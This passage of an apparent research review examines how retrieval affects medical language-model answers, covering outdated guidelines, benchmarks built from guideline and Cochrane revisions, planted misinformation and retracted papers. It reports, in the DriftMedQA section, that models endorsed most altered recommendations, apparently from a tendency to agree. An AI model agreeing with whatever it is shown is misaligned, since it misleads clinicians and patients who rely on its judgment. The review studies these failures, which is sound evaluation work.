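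A developer therefore can't look up the effect of retrieval in the literature. Kim and colleagues suggest testing a system with and without retrieval on a small set of one's own questions. In the longer run, they suggest building systems that search only when the model's knowledge seems insufficient, which depends on the model detecting gaps in its knowledge.

### What changes with newer models

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and much stronger models have replaced them. The models that Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested in 2026 are about as old. The model closest to current systems is GPT-5, which Vollmer and colleagues tested in July 2026, although newer models have since replaced it too.

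Retrieval did not clearly raise GPT-5's accuracy on the main 50 questions, but it cut the share of its answers with a hallucination from 28% to 4%. Across all five models, the share fell from 42% to 4%. Grounded answers averaged 264 words instead of 484, which may explain part of the drop because shorter answers leave less room for error. The drop remained when the researchers adjusted for length.

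The size of the reduction depends on who judges the answers. In an earlier round, three surgeons flagged hallucinations in 1.3% of the answers from Mistral Small without the guideline, whereas the automated judge later flagged 36%. The surgeons had also flagged 7.3% of the answers from a version of GPT-5 with the guideline. The researchers treat the judge's figures as replacing the earlier ones, and in a later round the surgeons and the judge reported similar overall rates. Even so, the hallucination rate is not a stable measure of how often a model invents things if a change of definition can move it from 1.3% to 36%.

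Blinding failed as well. The team removed citations from the answers to hide which ones had used the guideline, but the surgeons still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. A surgeon who expected grounded answers to be better could therefore have scored them higher. The judge's agreement with the surgeons does not rule out this bias, because the judge saw the same stripped text and the team had checked its scores against theirs. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge this and put most weight on measures that software can compute from the search records, such as whether a citation leads to a passage the model received, but these measures assess faithfulness rather than correctness.

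Stronger models may also make fewer errors when a search returns irrelevant passages. When GPT-4o cited an irrelevant passage, 95% of its statements were still true, compared with 86% for Llama 3.1 8B. If that trend has continued, retrieval should now do less harm when it fails and add less accuracy on questions a model can already answer. No comparison here tests the newest models on both kinds of question.

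### When the answer key comes from an authority

Vollmer and colleagues took their answer key from the guideline they gave the models, and they acknowledge that it is unsurprising if a model scores higher on a guideline it can read. The guideline is the proper key for 39 of the 50 questions, which asked about its specific content or the strength of a recommendation. For example, the correct answer to a question about what grade the guideline gives a treatment is the grade printed there, even if it is undeserved. The other 11 questions asked for clinical decisions, on which the guideline could be wrong.

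An answer key copied from the source exaggerates the benefit of grounding. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the source gets 900 right and the model alone gets 800, so always following the source produces a true gain of 100 correct answers. Scored against the source, however, the grounded system gets all 1,000. If the questions are all yes-or-no, the model alone gets 840, which includes the 770 that both get right and the 70 that both get wrong, because each question has only one possible wrong answer. The measured gain is 160 because the 30 errors that grounding introduced are counted as 30 more repairs.

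The test would be even more misleading with a worse source. When the source was right on only 750 of the questions, following it lowered the model's accuracy by five points. The grounded system always follows its source, so it would still get full marks against an answer key copied from that source, however bad it was, and the model alone would score lower.

The hallucination figures have the same weakness, because an answer that contradicts the key could count as a hallucination. The German guideline dates from March 2021, and the last models answered in July 2026. If a model's training data included a later trial that overturned a recommendation, and the model advised accordingly, the judge could have marked the better answer as a hallucination. Retrieval would then have lowered the measured hallucination rate by making the model repeat the older advice.

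Kim and colleagues avoided the inflated gain because their reference answers did not come from the documents they searched. But their experts marked a statement false if it contradicted either the reference answer or established medical knowledge. Exam keys also rest on established knowledge, so a correct answer that went against accepted practice could still have been marked wrong.

Researchers could detect some of these mistakes by scoring the model's answers against later and better evidence. For example, they could ground a model in the 2005 stroke guidelines and compare its advice on stockings with the result of CLOTS 1.

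## What retrieval does to outdated answers

To score a model's answers against later evidence, researchers need questions whose accepted answer has changed, with both the old and new answers on record. Several teams have built tests of this kind from successive editions of reviews and guidelines.

### Reviews that changed their verdict

Vladika and colleagues built their test from the abstracts of Cochrane's systematic reviews, which Cochrane often updates as new evidence arrives. They had GPT-4o mini turn each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information). The full set, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions with verdicts. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the 512 whose verdict had changed make up a second set, MedChangeQA. Two annotators checked every verdict in MedChangeQA by hand.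 They also checked a sample of 100 from the full set and found 92% of the verdicts correct.

The old verdict was "not enough information" for 237 of the 512 questions. A model that repeats this verdict gives an outdated answer but doesn't recommend a useless treatment. One of these questions is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2011 the review called for better trials, and in 2019 it concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, which changed the verdict to "supported".

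The researchers asked eight models the 512 questions without giving them any documents, then scored the answers against both the old verdicts and the new ones. The score is an average F1 across the three verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 100. For "supported", F1 combines the share of a model's "supported" answers that are right with the share of supported claims it finds, and the other two verdicts are scored the same way.

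| Model | F1 against old verdicts | F1 against new verdicts | Answers matching the old verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |

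Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts better than the new ones. But random guessing would score about 33 against either set, so these figures are weak evidence that the models had memorised outdated conclusions. The figures are also consistent with the models mostly being unable to do the task.

The models' explanations are more persuasive. When asked whether probiotics prevent a dangerous bowel disease in very premature babies, Mistral said yes and cited a Cochrane review from 2014. The 2023 edition was more cautious and concluded that larger trials were needed. Even this case is debatable, because the newer review rated the evidence as low to moderate certainty and did not find that probiotics fail.

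Retrieval helped somewhat. When the researchers added the abstract of PubMed's first search result to the prompt, all five models they tested scored higher against the new verdicts, with gains ranging from 3.2 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 16.2 for Qwen. Qwen went from the lowest score to the highest, but its new score was only 42.2. The researchers used the first result whatever its date, so some of the abstracts may have been outdated themselves.

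### A test built from guideline histories

Guidelines make a more practical test because they set out what doctors should do. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched a public archive of medical papers and found 23,195 that looked like guidelines. They used a language model to pick out those issued by a professional society and to look for earlier editions by the same society on the same topic. After a second search for missing editions, they had 3,411 guideline histories.

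Where the archive held the full text of both editions of a guideline, a model listed the recommendations that had changed. A separate model scored whether the old and new versions of each recommendation concerned the same decision for the same patients. This left 721 changes, and a model wrote an exam-style question for each. Every question describes a case and names a guideline and its year. The options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two distractors that match neither edition, and "I do not know". The set is called TempoMed-Bench.

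One question is about a Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver. Under the Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline, she was not obese because her index was below the threshold of 25. Under the 2024 guideline, her waist measurement can confirm excess fat, and her diabetes and liver disease then make the diagnosis clinical obesity.

Another case is a less clean test. It describes a radiotherapy department that wants automatic alerts for its safety checklists. Among the answer choices, only the current recommendation mentions such alerts, and one wrong choice would remove human verification altogether, so a model could answer correctly without knowing the guideline.

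Without retrieval, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 chose it 71.1%. GPT-5's wrong choices were usually the outdated advice, which made up 15.1% of its answers, compared with 2.9% for the two distractors combined. Smaller models' mistakes were spread more evenly between outdated advice and distractors. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, chose the outdated option 25.3% of the time and a distractor 14.0%. GPT-4o scored only 45.0%, largely because it answered "I do not know" to more than a third of the questions.

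The researchers then asked what the older guideline had recommended, changing only the year in each question. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on current guidance. A doctor would need this knowledge to judge whether a past treatment was reasonable at the time. Part of the drop may come from the test itself, because the model that wrote the cases treated the current recommendation as the right answer, so the case details may fit that recommendation better than the older one.

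In a stricter test, the models had to say, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether the guideline then in force supported the old advice and whether it supported the new. GPT-5 switched from old to new at the right time in only 3.6% of the histories, and Guan and colleagues classed 78% of its answer patterns as inconsistent. However, each history requires 54 answers, two for each year, so if one wrong answer is enough to fail a history, a model that was right 95% of the time would pass only about 6% of them.

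### Gradual decline or a sudden drop

Guan and colleagues found that accuracy declined roughly in a straight line as guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the cutoff date where a model's training data ends. The decline was present even among guidelines published well before the cutoff. They suggest that older guidelines appear more often in training text because other documents have had longer to cite them.

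Vladika and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in OLMo 2's public training data, where the titles of older Cochrane reviews appear more often than those of newer ones. The models they tested also scored lower on reviews from every year after 2016 than on reviews from any year up to 2016, although the training data ran to 2023.

*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* reports a sharp jump in accuracy between models with earlier and later knowledge cutoffs. Its 363 questions cover changes between the August 2021 and June 2023 editions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 guideline. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, whose cutoffs came before the newer edition, did significantly worse than GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, which all scored over 90%.

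Both results could be right. The COVID-19 study compares different models on one guideline, and the two with early cutoffs are also weaker in general, so the cutoff may not explain the whole gap. COVID-19 guidance was also discussed far more than most, so a few months of new text may have been enough for a model to learn it. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, four months after the newer edition came out. For a less discussed guideline, a model whose cutoff is later than the publication date may still not have learned the current advice.

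### Mixed results from search tools

Retrieval should be most useful for guidance that a model has not learned. Guan and colleagues tested this with two existing systems. ToolUniverse gives a model a large collection of biomedical tools, including searches of PubMed and drug data. Biomni is a general-purpose biomedical research agent that plans and carries out its own steps.

| Model | Tools | Accuracy on current guidance | Accuracy on older guidance |
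|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

On questions about current guidance, ToolUniverse removed about a quarter of GPT-5's errors, while Biomni slightly lowered its accuracy. With either system, GPT-4.1's score changed by only about eight or nine questions out of 721, which could easily be chance. ToolUniverse and Biomni both improved accuracy on questions about older guidance, but even the best combination got only about half of them right.

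The scores without tools are higher here than in the paper's main results, where GPT-5 had 70.7% and GPT-4.1 had 71.1%. The paper gives no reason, but the difference probably comes from unanswered questions. In the main results, 8.9% of GPT-5's answers were invalid and 2.5% were "I do not know". Leaving those out gives

70.7 / (100 − 8.9 − 2.5) = 79.8%,

which is almost exactly the higher figure. The same calculation for GPT-4.1, with 9.0% of answers invalid, gives 78.1%, an exact match.

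If the scores with tools also leave out unanswered questions, a system could look better by failing to answer the hard ones. If they count every question, the fair baselines are the lower ones, and retrieval helped in all four cases. GPT-5 would then have gained 14.6 points with ToolUniverse and 5.9 with Biomni. The paper's conclusion that search tools bring only limited improvement would be too pessimistic in that case.

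The paper also prints the search record of one failure. The question was what monitoring a 2022 Spanish guideline recommends after drug treatment for a gastrointestinal stromal tumour, a rare cancer of the digestive tract. The system found the guideline, but the model still answered wrongly. Guan and colleagues attribute the mistake mainly to conflict between the guideline and other documents that web searches had added to the prompt.

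Another possible cause is that the model never received a readable copy of the recommendation it needed. According to the record, the system fetched the guideline's abstract, which contains no advice on monitoring, and most of the search previews show only titles and general remarks about treatment. One preview includes a sentence recommending closer follow-up for two years after the drug is stopped, but its words are interleaved with a reference to the 2016 edition, apparently because software read straight across two columns of a page. Supplying the full text would solve that problem, but other documents could still interfere.

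### Accepting new advice without rejecting the old

A multiple-choice question makes a model choose between old and new advice, but in practice a doctor may mention only one treatment and ask whether it is appropriate. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested this second case with 195 recommendations from current guidelines on diabetes and HIV. For each one they wrote a contradictory "outdated" version, for example by changing a diagnostic threshold or swapping one drug for another. They then had a model place both versions in patient scenarios to create DriftMedQA, a benchmark of 4,290 scenarios.

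GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the altered ones. Qwen2.5 72B endorsed 92% and rejected 28%. A model that agreed with everything would endorse all the current recommendations and reject none of the altered ones. Much of the models' apparent knowledge of current guidance may therefore be a tendency to agree. The smaller Ministral 8B rejected 80% of the altered versions, the most of any model.

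Wu and colleagues also measured how often a model contradicted itself by endorsing both versions, as a share of the pairs for which it endorsed at least one. They then added retrieval from an index that contained only the 195 current recommendations. Every model they tested with retrieval endorsed current advice more often, but two small models got worse at rejecting the altered advice. The contradiction rate rose from 34% to 40% for Ministral 8B and from 45% to 70% for Llama 3 8B. One possible reason is that the two versions closely resemble each other, so a model that misses the difference could take the retrieved passage as support for the altered one.

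None of the altered advice was ever official, so a model's training text may not contain it. The test measures how well models notice a wrong detail more than how well they remember outdated guidance. Wu and colleagues call the benchmark ConflictMedQA in the published version, and the abstract refers to rejecting "incorrect recommendations", which is a better description.

Models also make mistakes with real revisions, even when they are given the right evidence. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, extracted 1,709 changes from the histories that Guan's team had collected. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the new guideline, then asked for an updated recommendation. Of the answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14, 98.0% reflected the change, 91.6%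 were clinically correct, and 77.9% included every important part of the change.

Qwen3 4B, a small model, had particular difficulty when a guideline replaced one piece of advice with another. It recognised 94.5% of these replacements but fully incorporated only 41.1%. Across all types of change, common faults included omitting a condition on the advice and misstating how strongly the guideline recommended it.

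GPT-5 extracted the changes, verified them and graded the answers, so its mistakes could have affected every stage. As a check, two surgeons graded a sample of 300 answers and found a slightly larger gap between recognising a change and fully incorporating it than GPT-5 had. They judged 144 of the answers incomplete and 61 of those clinically incorrect, so the missing details often mattered. About 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were clinically wrong even with the right evidence in the prompt, and better search would not fix those.

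### Running the hindsight test

Changed guidance also makes it possible to measure the cost of deferring to a source that turned out to be wrong, by counting the questions a model gets right alone but wrong when grounded in the old source. If *E* is the number it gets right alone and *W* is the number of those it then gets wrong, the rate is

*W* / *E*.

For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 87 medical reversals, including the withdrawal of routine advice to take vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures, and another 230 reversals from law, software and platform policy. They first asked the model about each reversal without documents. Then they added one outdated statement with its year and told the model to follow the statement if it conflicted with what the model had learned in training.

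| Model | Medical questions right alone (*E*) | Wrong after the old statement (*W*) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 37 | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 | 58 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51 | 39 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55 | 47 | 85% |

Outdated statements misled even the larger and more knowledgeable models. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly on its own, but an outdated statement overturned 74 of those answers (89%). Given the current statement instead, each of the four models in the table answered at least 86 of the 87 questions correctly. Llama 3.1 70B answered all 87 correctly with current statements, but outdated ones overturned nearly all the answers it had gotten right on its own.

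The instruction to follow the document accounts for much of the effect. Without it, and with a neutral heading, the old statement overturned 30% of Llama 8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen 7B's. The instruction raised those figures to 66% and 75% on the same questions. But some instruction of this kind is hard to avoid in a grounded system.

Dates alone reduced outdated answers only modestly. Ahmed and colleagues asked about each of 50 reversals twice, using the same old evidence but with the question dated once before the advice expired and once after. Given only the dates, the four open models gave the old answer 4 to 14 percentage points less often after the advice had expired. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The smaller models improved much less.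 If nobody knew the expiry date when a guideline was published, a developer would have to add it later.

GPT-5.5's 89% comes from a test in which every document was out of date, so it is not an error rate for grounded systems in general. Suppose 10 of 1,000 questions concern reversed advice, the index contains only the old version, and the model alone would get 9 of the 10 right. At GPT-5.5's rate, deferring to the old advice would introduce 8 errors. Grounding repaired far more errors, 130, in the earlier worked example, though a reversed recommendation may do more harm than an ordinary mistake.

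The documents were also much simpler than real ones: each was a single sentence giving a year and a recommended approach. A real guideline explains its reasoning, which could make a model defer to it more, but a real search would often also find newer sources, which could make the model defer less to an outdated one. Zeng and colleagues included a similar condition, in which models saw only the old recommendation and had to give current advice, but their main analyses cover the condition with new evidence. A fuller test would restrict an entire index to documents published before a certain date, ask a broad set of questions, and count both the errors that retrieval fixed and those it introduced.

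Even that test would mostly measure the harm from documents that are already out of date. Today's models have often learned about a reversal from their training data, so an outdated document can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If nobody has discovered a mistake yet, the training data can't include the later evidence against it. To study such mistakes, researchers would need a model whose training data ended before the reversal. As with the stockings, such a model would probably give the mistaken advice with or without the guideline, so few of its errors would be counted as deference.

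## Experiments that give the model wrong or conflicting documents

Ahmed and colleagues gave each model a single outdated statement, but a real search usually returns several passages, which may disagree. Other researchers have given models sets of conflicting documents, planted false advice in hospital notes, and asked them about retracted papers.

### Abstracts that contradict one another

Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, built a test from patient information published by Australia's drug regulator. For each of 1,476 medicines they asked six questions, such as how to use the drug and what side effects it has, and treated the regulator's text as the correct answer. They then searched PubMed for abstracts from 1975 to 2025 and kept up to 20 per question. They found abstracts for 1,074 of the medicines.

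Five models answered each question from three sets of five abstracts, one set at a time. The first set contained the abstracts most similar to the question. The second contained those that contradicted the rest of the pool most, and the third those that contradicted it least, according to software that scores pairs of sentences for contradiction. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with the regulator's text.

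| Model | Most similar set | Least contradictory set | Most contradictory set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 0.154 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| Gemma 3 0.27B | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.114 | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| Med-LLaMA3 8B | 0.156 | 0.137 | 0.134 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.163 | 0.140 | 0.131 |
| Average | 0.131 | 0.118 | 0.114 |

Javadi and colleagues report that the score fell by an average of 18.2% from the most similar set to the most contradictory one, but their table gives a fall of 12% to 13%, depending on whether one averages the five percentages or the five scores. Mixtral's score fell by 20% and Falcon3's by 4%.

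Contradiction accounts for only part of that smaller fall, since about three quarters of it already appears with the least contradictory set. Those abstracts were less similar to the question than the "most similar" set, and probably older, because the formula for choosing the "most similar" set also favors recent publication. Going from the least to the most contradictory set lowered the average score by 3.5%. That figure may understate the effect of contradiction, since the average question had only 14 abstracts to choose from, and the two sets of five had to overlap when a question had fewer than ten.

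Word overlap is also a weak measure of whether medical advice is correct. A common version of the score divides twice the number of shared words by the total number of words in both texts. If the reference answer is "Do not take this medicine with alcohol", the answer "Take this medicine with alcohol" shares five words with it and scores 10/12, or 0.83. "Avoid drinking while on these tablets" is good advice but scores 0.

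The models also had instructions to reply "Insufficient evidence" if the abstracts did not answer the question. That reply shares almost no words with the regulator's text, so a model that sensibly declined to answer would score about as badly as one that made something up. If contradictory abstracts led models to decline more often, the average score would fall even if they made no more false statements. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of abstracts changes the wording of answers, but it does not show how often contradictions make them wrong.

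### Web pages with opposite answers

Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem of word overlap. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) contains 81 health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight, and 920 pairs of web pages that give opposite answers to them. The questions and pages come from TREC, a long-running series of tests for search engines, whose assessors had judged which answer each page supported. The wrong pages, which average more than 2,000 words, are ordinary web pages that contradict the scientific evidence and were not written for the experiment.

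Each model answered with no page, with the correct page, with the wrong page, and with both pages in either order. The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the eight models.

| Model | No page | Correct page | Wrong page | Both, correct first | Both, wrong first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Meditron3 8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
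| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |

The scores without a page were only slightly better than a model would have got by always answering "no", which was the right answer in 73.5% of cases.

These figures show how reliable a source has to be before it helps a particular model. If a search returns one page, and that page is correct with probability *s*, GPT-4o's expected accuracy is

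97.5% × *s* + 64.5% × (1 − *s*),

which exceeds its 77.5% without a page once *s* is above 39%. For GPT-4.1 mini the threshold is 71%, mainly because wrong pages misled it much more often. Llama 3.1 8B did worse even with correct pages, so no source would have been good enough.

A wrong page did less damage when the prompt also contained a correct one. GPT-4o was more accurate with both pages than with neither, whichever came first. But the order made a difference of 13 percentage points, and the models did not all favour the same position. The order had almost no effect on Meditron3, a version of Llama trained further on medical text. Many RAG systems order passages by their similarity to the question, so a correct page could lose its influence because its wording was less similar.

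The prompt told models to answer from the page they were given, so some of the errors with wrong pages came from following instructions. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a wrong page changed an answer that the model had gotten right without a page, which was 58.7% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 31.9% for Meditron3. Ahmed and colleagues found a rate of 66% for the same Llama model with outdated statements, but their documents were single sentences and their prompt more strongly instructed the model to defer to them.

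Even expert-checked benchmark answers can be unreliable. On the coffee question, the page labelled correct recommends green coffee for weight loss, but the supporting evidence is a meta-analysis of caffeine. "Green coffee extract reduces obesity" is also one of the claims that Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) took from retracted papers in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* A retraction does not prove that a claim is false, but a model would have had reason to doubt this page.

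### False advice in hospital notes

Researchers can control an error more tightly by writing it themselves. An early example is ClashEval (2024), part of which used drug information from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors. According to Zhang and colleagues, ClashEval used GPT-4o to change the doses so that they contradicted the original pages. An altered dose can look ordinary, which makes it a hard test for a model that can't recall the correct one.

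Mahmud Omar and others at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, ran a much larger experiment, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, two physicians added one false recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. The team also selected 140 examples of health misinformation from online forums. A third set contained invented clinical cases (300, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*). The team asked models to identify any incorrect or fabricated medical information. Accounts differ on the scale, with nine models and more than a million prompts in the Mount Sinai release, but 20 models and 3.4 million prompts in others.

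Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, reports that models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of cases with discharge notes and 8.9% of cases with Reddit posts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) puts the figure across all the material at about 32%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, and the highest rate for any model was 63.6%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged above 45%, and those with more than 30 billion were mostly below 25%.

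The notes and the posts contained different claims, so the official format of the notes may not be why models believed them. Dennstädt supports the format explanation by describing the notes as containing "the same or similar false information". But the posts repeated popular myths, including one about putting garlic in the rectum, and a model's training data probably contains many articles debunking them. The false advice planted in the notes was milder and more obscure. One note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and another said to avoid citrus fruit before a laboratory test. Few web pages would have explained why such advice is wrong.

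The *FutureBench* results suggest that familiarity could explain much of the gap, since GPT-5.1 adopted false answers more than twice as often on questions from after its training data ended. Researchers could isolate the effect of format by putting the same claim in a discharge note and in a forum post.

The Mount Sinai team did hold the claims constant in another part of the experiment. They repeated each case with ten kinds of added argument, one of which was that a senior clinician had confirmed the statement. This endorsement made models more likely to accept false claims in the notes and the invented cases, though not in the forum posts. Saying that many people believed the claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points. So an appeal to medical authority can make a model more likely to accept the same claim. A guideline's title page might have a similar effect, but it is a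 different signal from a doctor vouching for a statement in the prompt.

The overall acceptance rates may underestimate those of a grounded system. The models' task in this experiment was to look for errors, whereas a typical RAG prompt tells a model to rely on the documents. In the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, that kind of instruction more than doubled the effect of outdated statements on Llama 3.1 8B.

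### Planted errors and learned errors

Planted errors also differ from the mistakes in real guidelines. Researchers usually plant errors that current medicine contradicts, so that the answer key is clear. A capable model has often learned the right answer, so it has to either follow the document or rely on its training. When the error comes from a real source, such as the 2005 advice on stockings, the model has usually learned the same mistake, and little in its training conflicts with the document.

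The earlier example of 1,000 questions shows how this changes the meaning of an acceptance rate. The source was wrong on 100 questions, and the model alone was also wrong on 70 of them. Suppose an experiment with planted errors finds that the model gives up a correct answer half the time. At that rate, it would make 15 new errors on the 30 questions it had answered correctly on its own. If it also repeats the 70 mistakes it shares with the source, the grounded system would be wrong on 85 of the 100 questions.

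The system repeats its source's mistakes 85% of the time, and the document causes the error 15% of the time. The planted-error rate of 50% therefore underestimates the first figure and overestimates the second. A hospital that wants to know how much of its system's advice is wrong needs the first figure, and a developer deciding whether to add retrieval needs the second. The other 70 errors also came with citations to the documents, although the documents didn't cause them.

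Planted errors can still show whether a model detects a mistake that its training contradicts, such as a misprinted dose, and they work well for comparing models. But a model that rejects all of them could still repeat every mistake that medicine currently accepts.

### Retracted papers

Retracted papers are closer to real source errors because somebody wrote them in earnest, a journal published them, and other documents repeated their findings before the retraction. A model may therefore have learned the claim, the retraction, both or neither.

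Thelwall and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini had learned many claims from retracted papers. They took 61 such claims, leaving out papers that journals had withdrawn only for duplicate publication or ethical breaches, and asked the model ten times whether each was true, without supplying any documents. The model agreed definitely or tentatively two thirds of the time, including with at least one claim that researchers had shown to be false more than a decade earlier. Some of the 61 claims may be true even though the papers were retracted, so the error rate is probably lower than two thirds.

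The same team gave GPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts of 217 prominent papers that journals had retracted or that had raised serious concerns, and asked it to assess each paper's quality 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and the model rated 190 of the papers fairly highly. The test is indirect because the team didn't ask about retraction, but a retraction seems clearly relevant to a paper's quality.

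Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The models could not search the web, but all the retractions dated from before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT-OSS 120B identified 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%), and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19 (12%). When a model identified a retraction, the reason it gave was usually partly or completely wrong.

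The models also missed largely the same papers. All three missed 125 of the 161, compared with about 98 expected if their answers had been unrelated. Asking the other two models would have caught few of the retractions that the first one missed.

Some of the failures may come from the prompt, which told models to answer from the title and abstract. The models often replied, correctly, that the text gave no sign of a retraction. When a paper's title began with the word "RETRACTED", models given the full text recognised its status in eight of nine attempts. Models given only titles and abstracts wrongly described papers in good standing as retracted in just 28 of nearly 49,000 usable answers. The models could evidently recognise a retraction notice in the text but seldom identified a retraction from memory, so a grounded system that indexes an old copy of a paper, without the notice, can't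 rely on the model to identify the retraction.

Results are mixed for tools with access to the web or a literature database. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, most of them medical. For each paper, they requested an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether a journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, handling all five requests correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, three tools designed for research, did not handle all five correctly for any paper.

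The research tools also recommended retracted work more often. SciSpace included the retracted paper in its overview or list of articles without a warning for 8 of the 15 topics, compared with 3 for ChatGPT 5 and 2 for Microsoft Copilot. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of the research tools rely on databases that aren't updated regularly. If so, using a more specialised collection made the tools more likely to recommend retracted work. But a tool could also avoid recommending a retracted paper by failing to find it, and 15 papers are too few to rank the tools with confidence.

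Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, gave three chatbots the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. DeepSeek used a retracted paper only once, but it invented references in 82 of its answers. ChatGPT drew on retracted papers in 74 answers and mentioned the retraction in 47 of them. Grok 3 drew on them in 69 answers and mentioned the retraction in 32, although one passage of the article gives 53 instead of 69.

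Each question asked for a specific study, so naming the retracted paper was usually the right answer. The mistake was naming it without a warning, which ChatGPT did in 27 answers and Grok in 37. An answer that relied on a retracted paper did not necessarily mislead the reader, because ChatGPT explained the reason for a retraction whenever it mentioned one.

### Weighing the studies behind a review

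In most of these experiments, one document is right and another is wrong. Medical studies more often differ in the strength of their evidence, and have to be weighed against each other. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. They built a benchmark, MedEvidence, from 284 findings in 100 Cochrane reviews, and gave 25 models the studies behind each finding, as full text where it was freely available and otherwise as abstracts.

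A typical question asks how an outcome under one treatment compares with the same outcome under another. The possible answers are higher, lower, no different, uncertain or not enough data, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did best among the models, matching the review on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched it on 60.4%. Clinicians also tried the task under a time limit, and the best of them scored higher than any model but below 75%. Some of the disagreement with the reviews may therefore reflect the difficulty of the judgment, or details that Cochrane's reviewers had but the test left out.

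Two of the paper's examples show models making opposite errors. In the first, three trials compared ways for untrained bystanders to perform CPR. None found a significant difference in survival, and a model concluded that survival did not differ. But the reviewers pooled the trials and found that survival was 21% higher with continuous chest compressions than with pauses for rescue breaths (interval 1% to 46%). Each trial had been too small to detect the benefit.

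The second example concerns a dangerous inflammatory reaction in people with HIV and a fungal infection. One of two studies found significantly more cases when patients started HIV drugs early, so the model answered that the risk was higher. The reviewers called the effect uncertain because there were few cases, the margins of error were wide, and the people diagnosing the reaction knew each patient's treatment. In both examples, the model seems to have relied on the individual studies' findings without considering how strong the evidence was.

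Overall, models matched the reviewers more often when the reviewers had rated the evidence as stronger, and they did worst when the right answer was that the effect was uncertain. Polzak and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to describe each study's design and grade its evidence, but the problem remained. Neither further training on medical text nor longer reasoning reliably helped.

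Conflict between studies appeared to matter even more. DeepSeek-V3 matched the review 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, and 41% when none did. However, the researchers used DeepSeek-V3 itself to decide which studies agreed, by giving it one study at a time and checking whether its answer matched the review. The 92% therefore comes from questions that DeepSeek-V3 had already answered correctly from each study alone, which makes them easy for that model. The 41% is a better result than it appears, since the model had to reach a conclusion it had not drawn from any single study.

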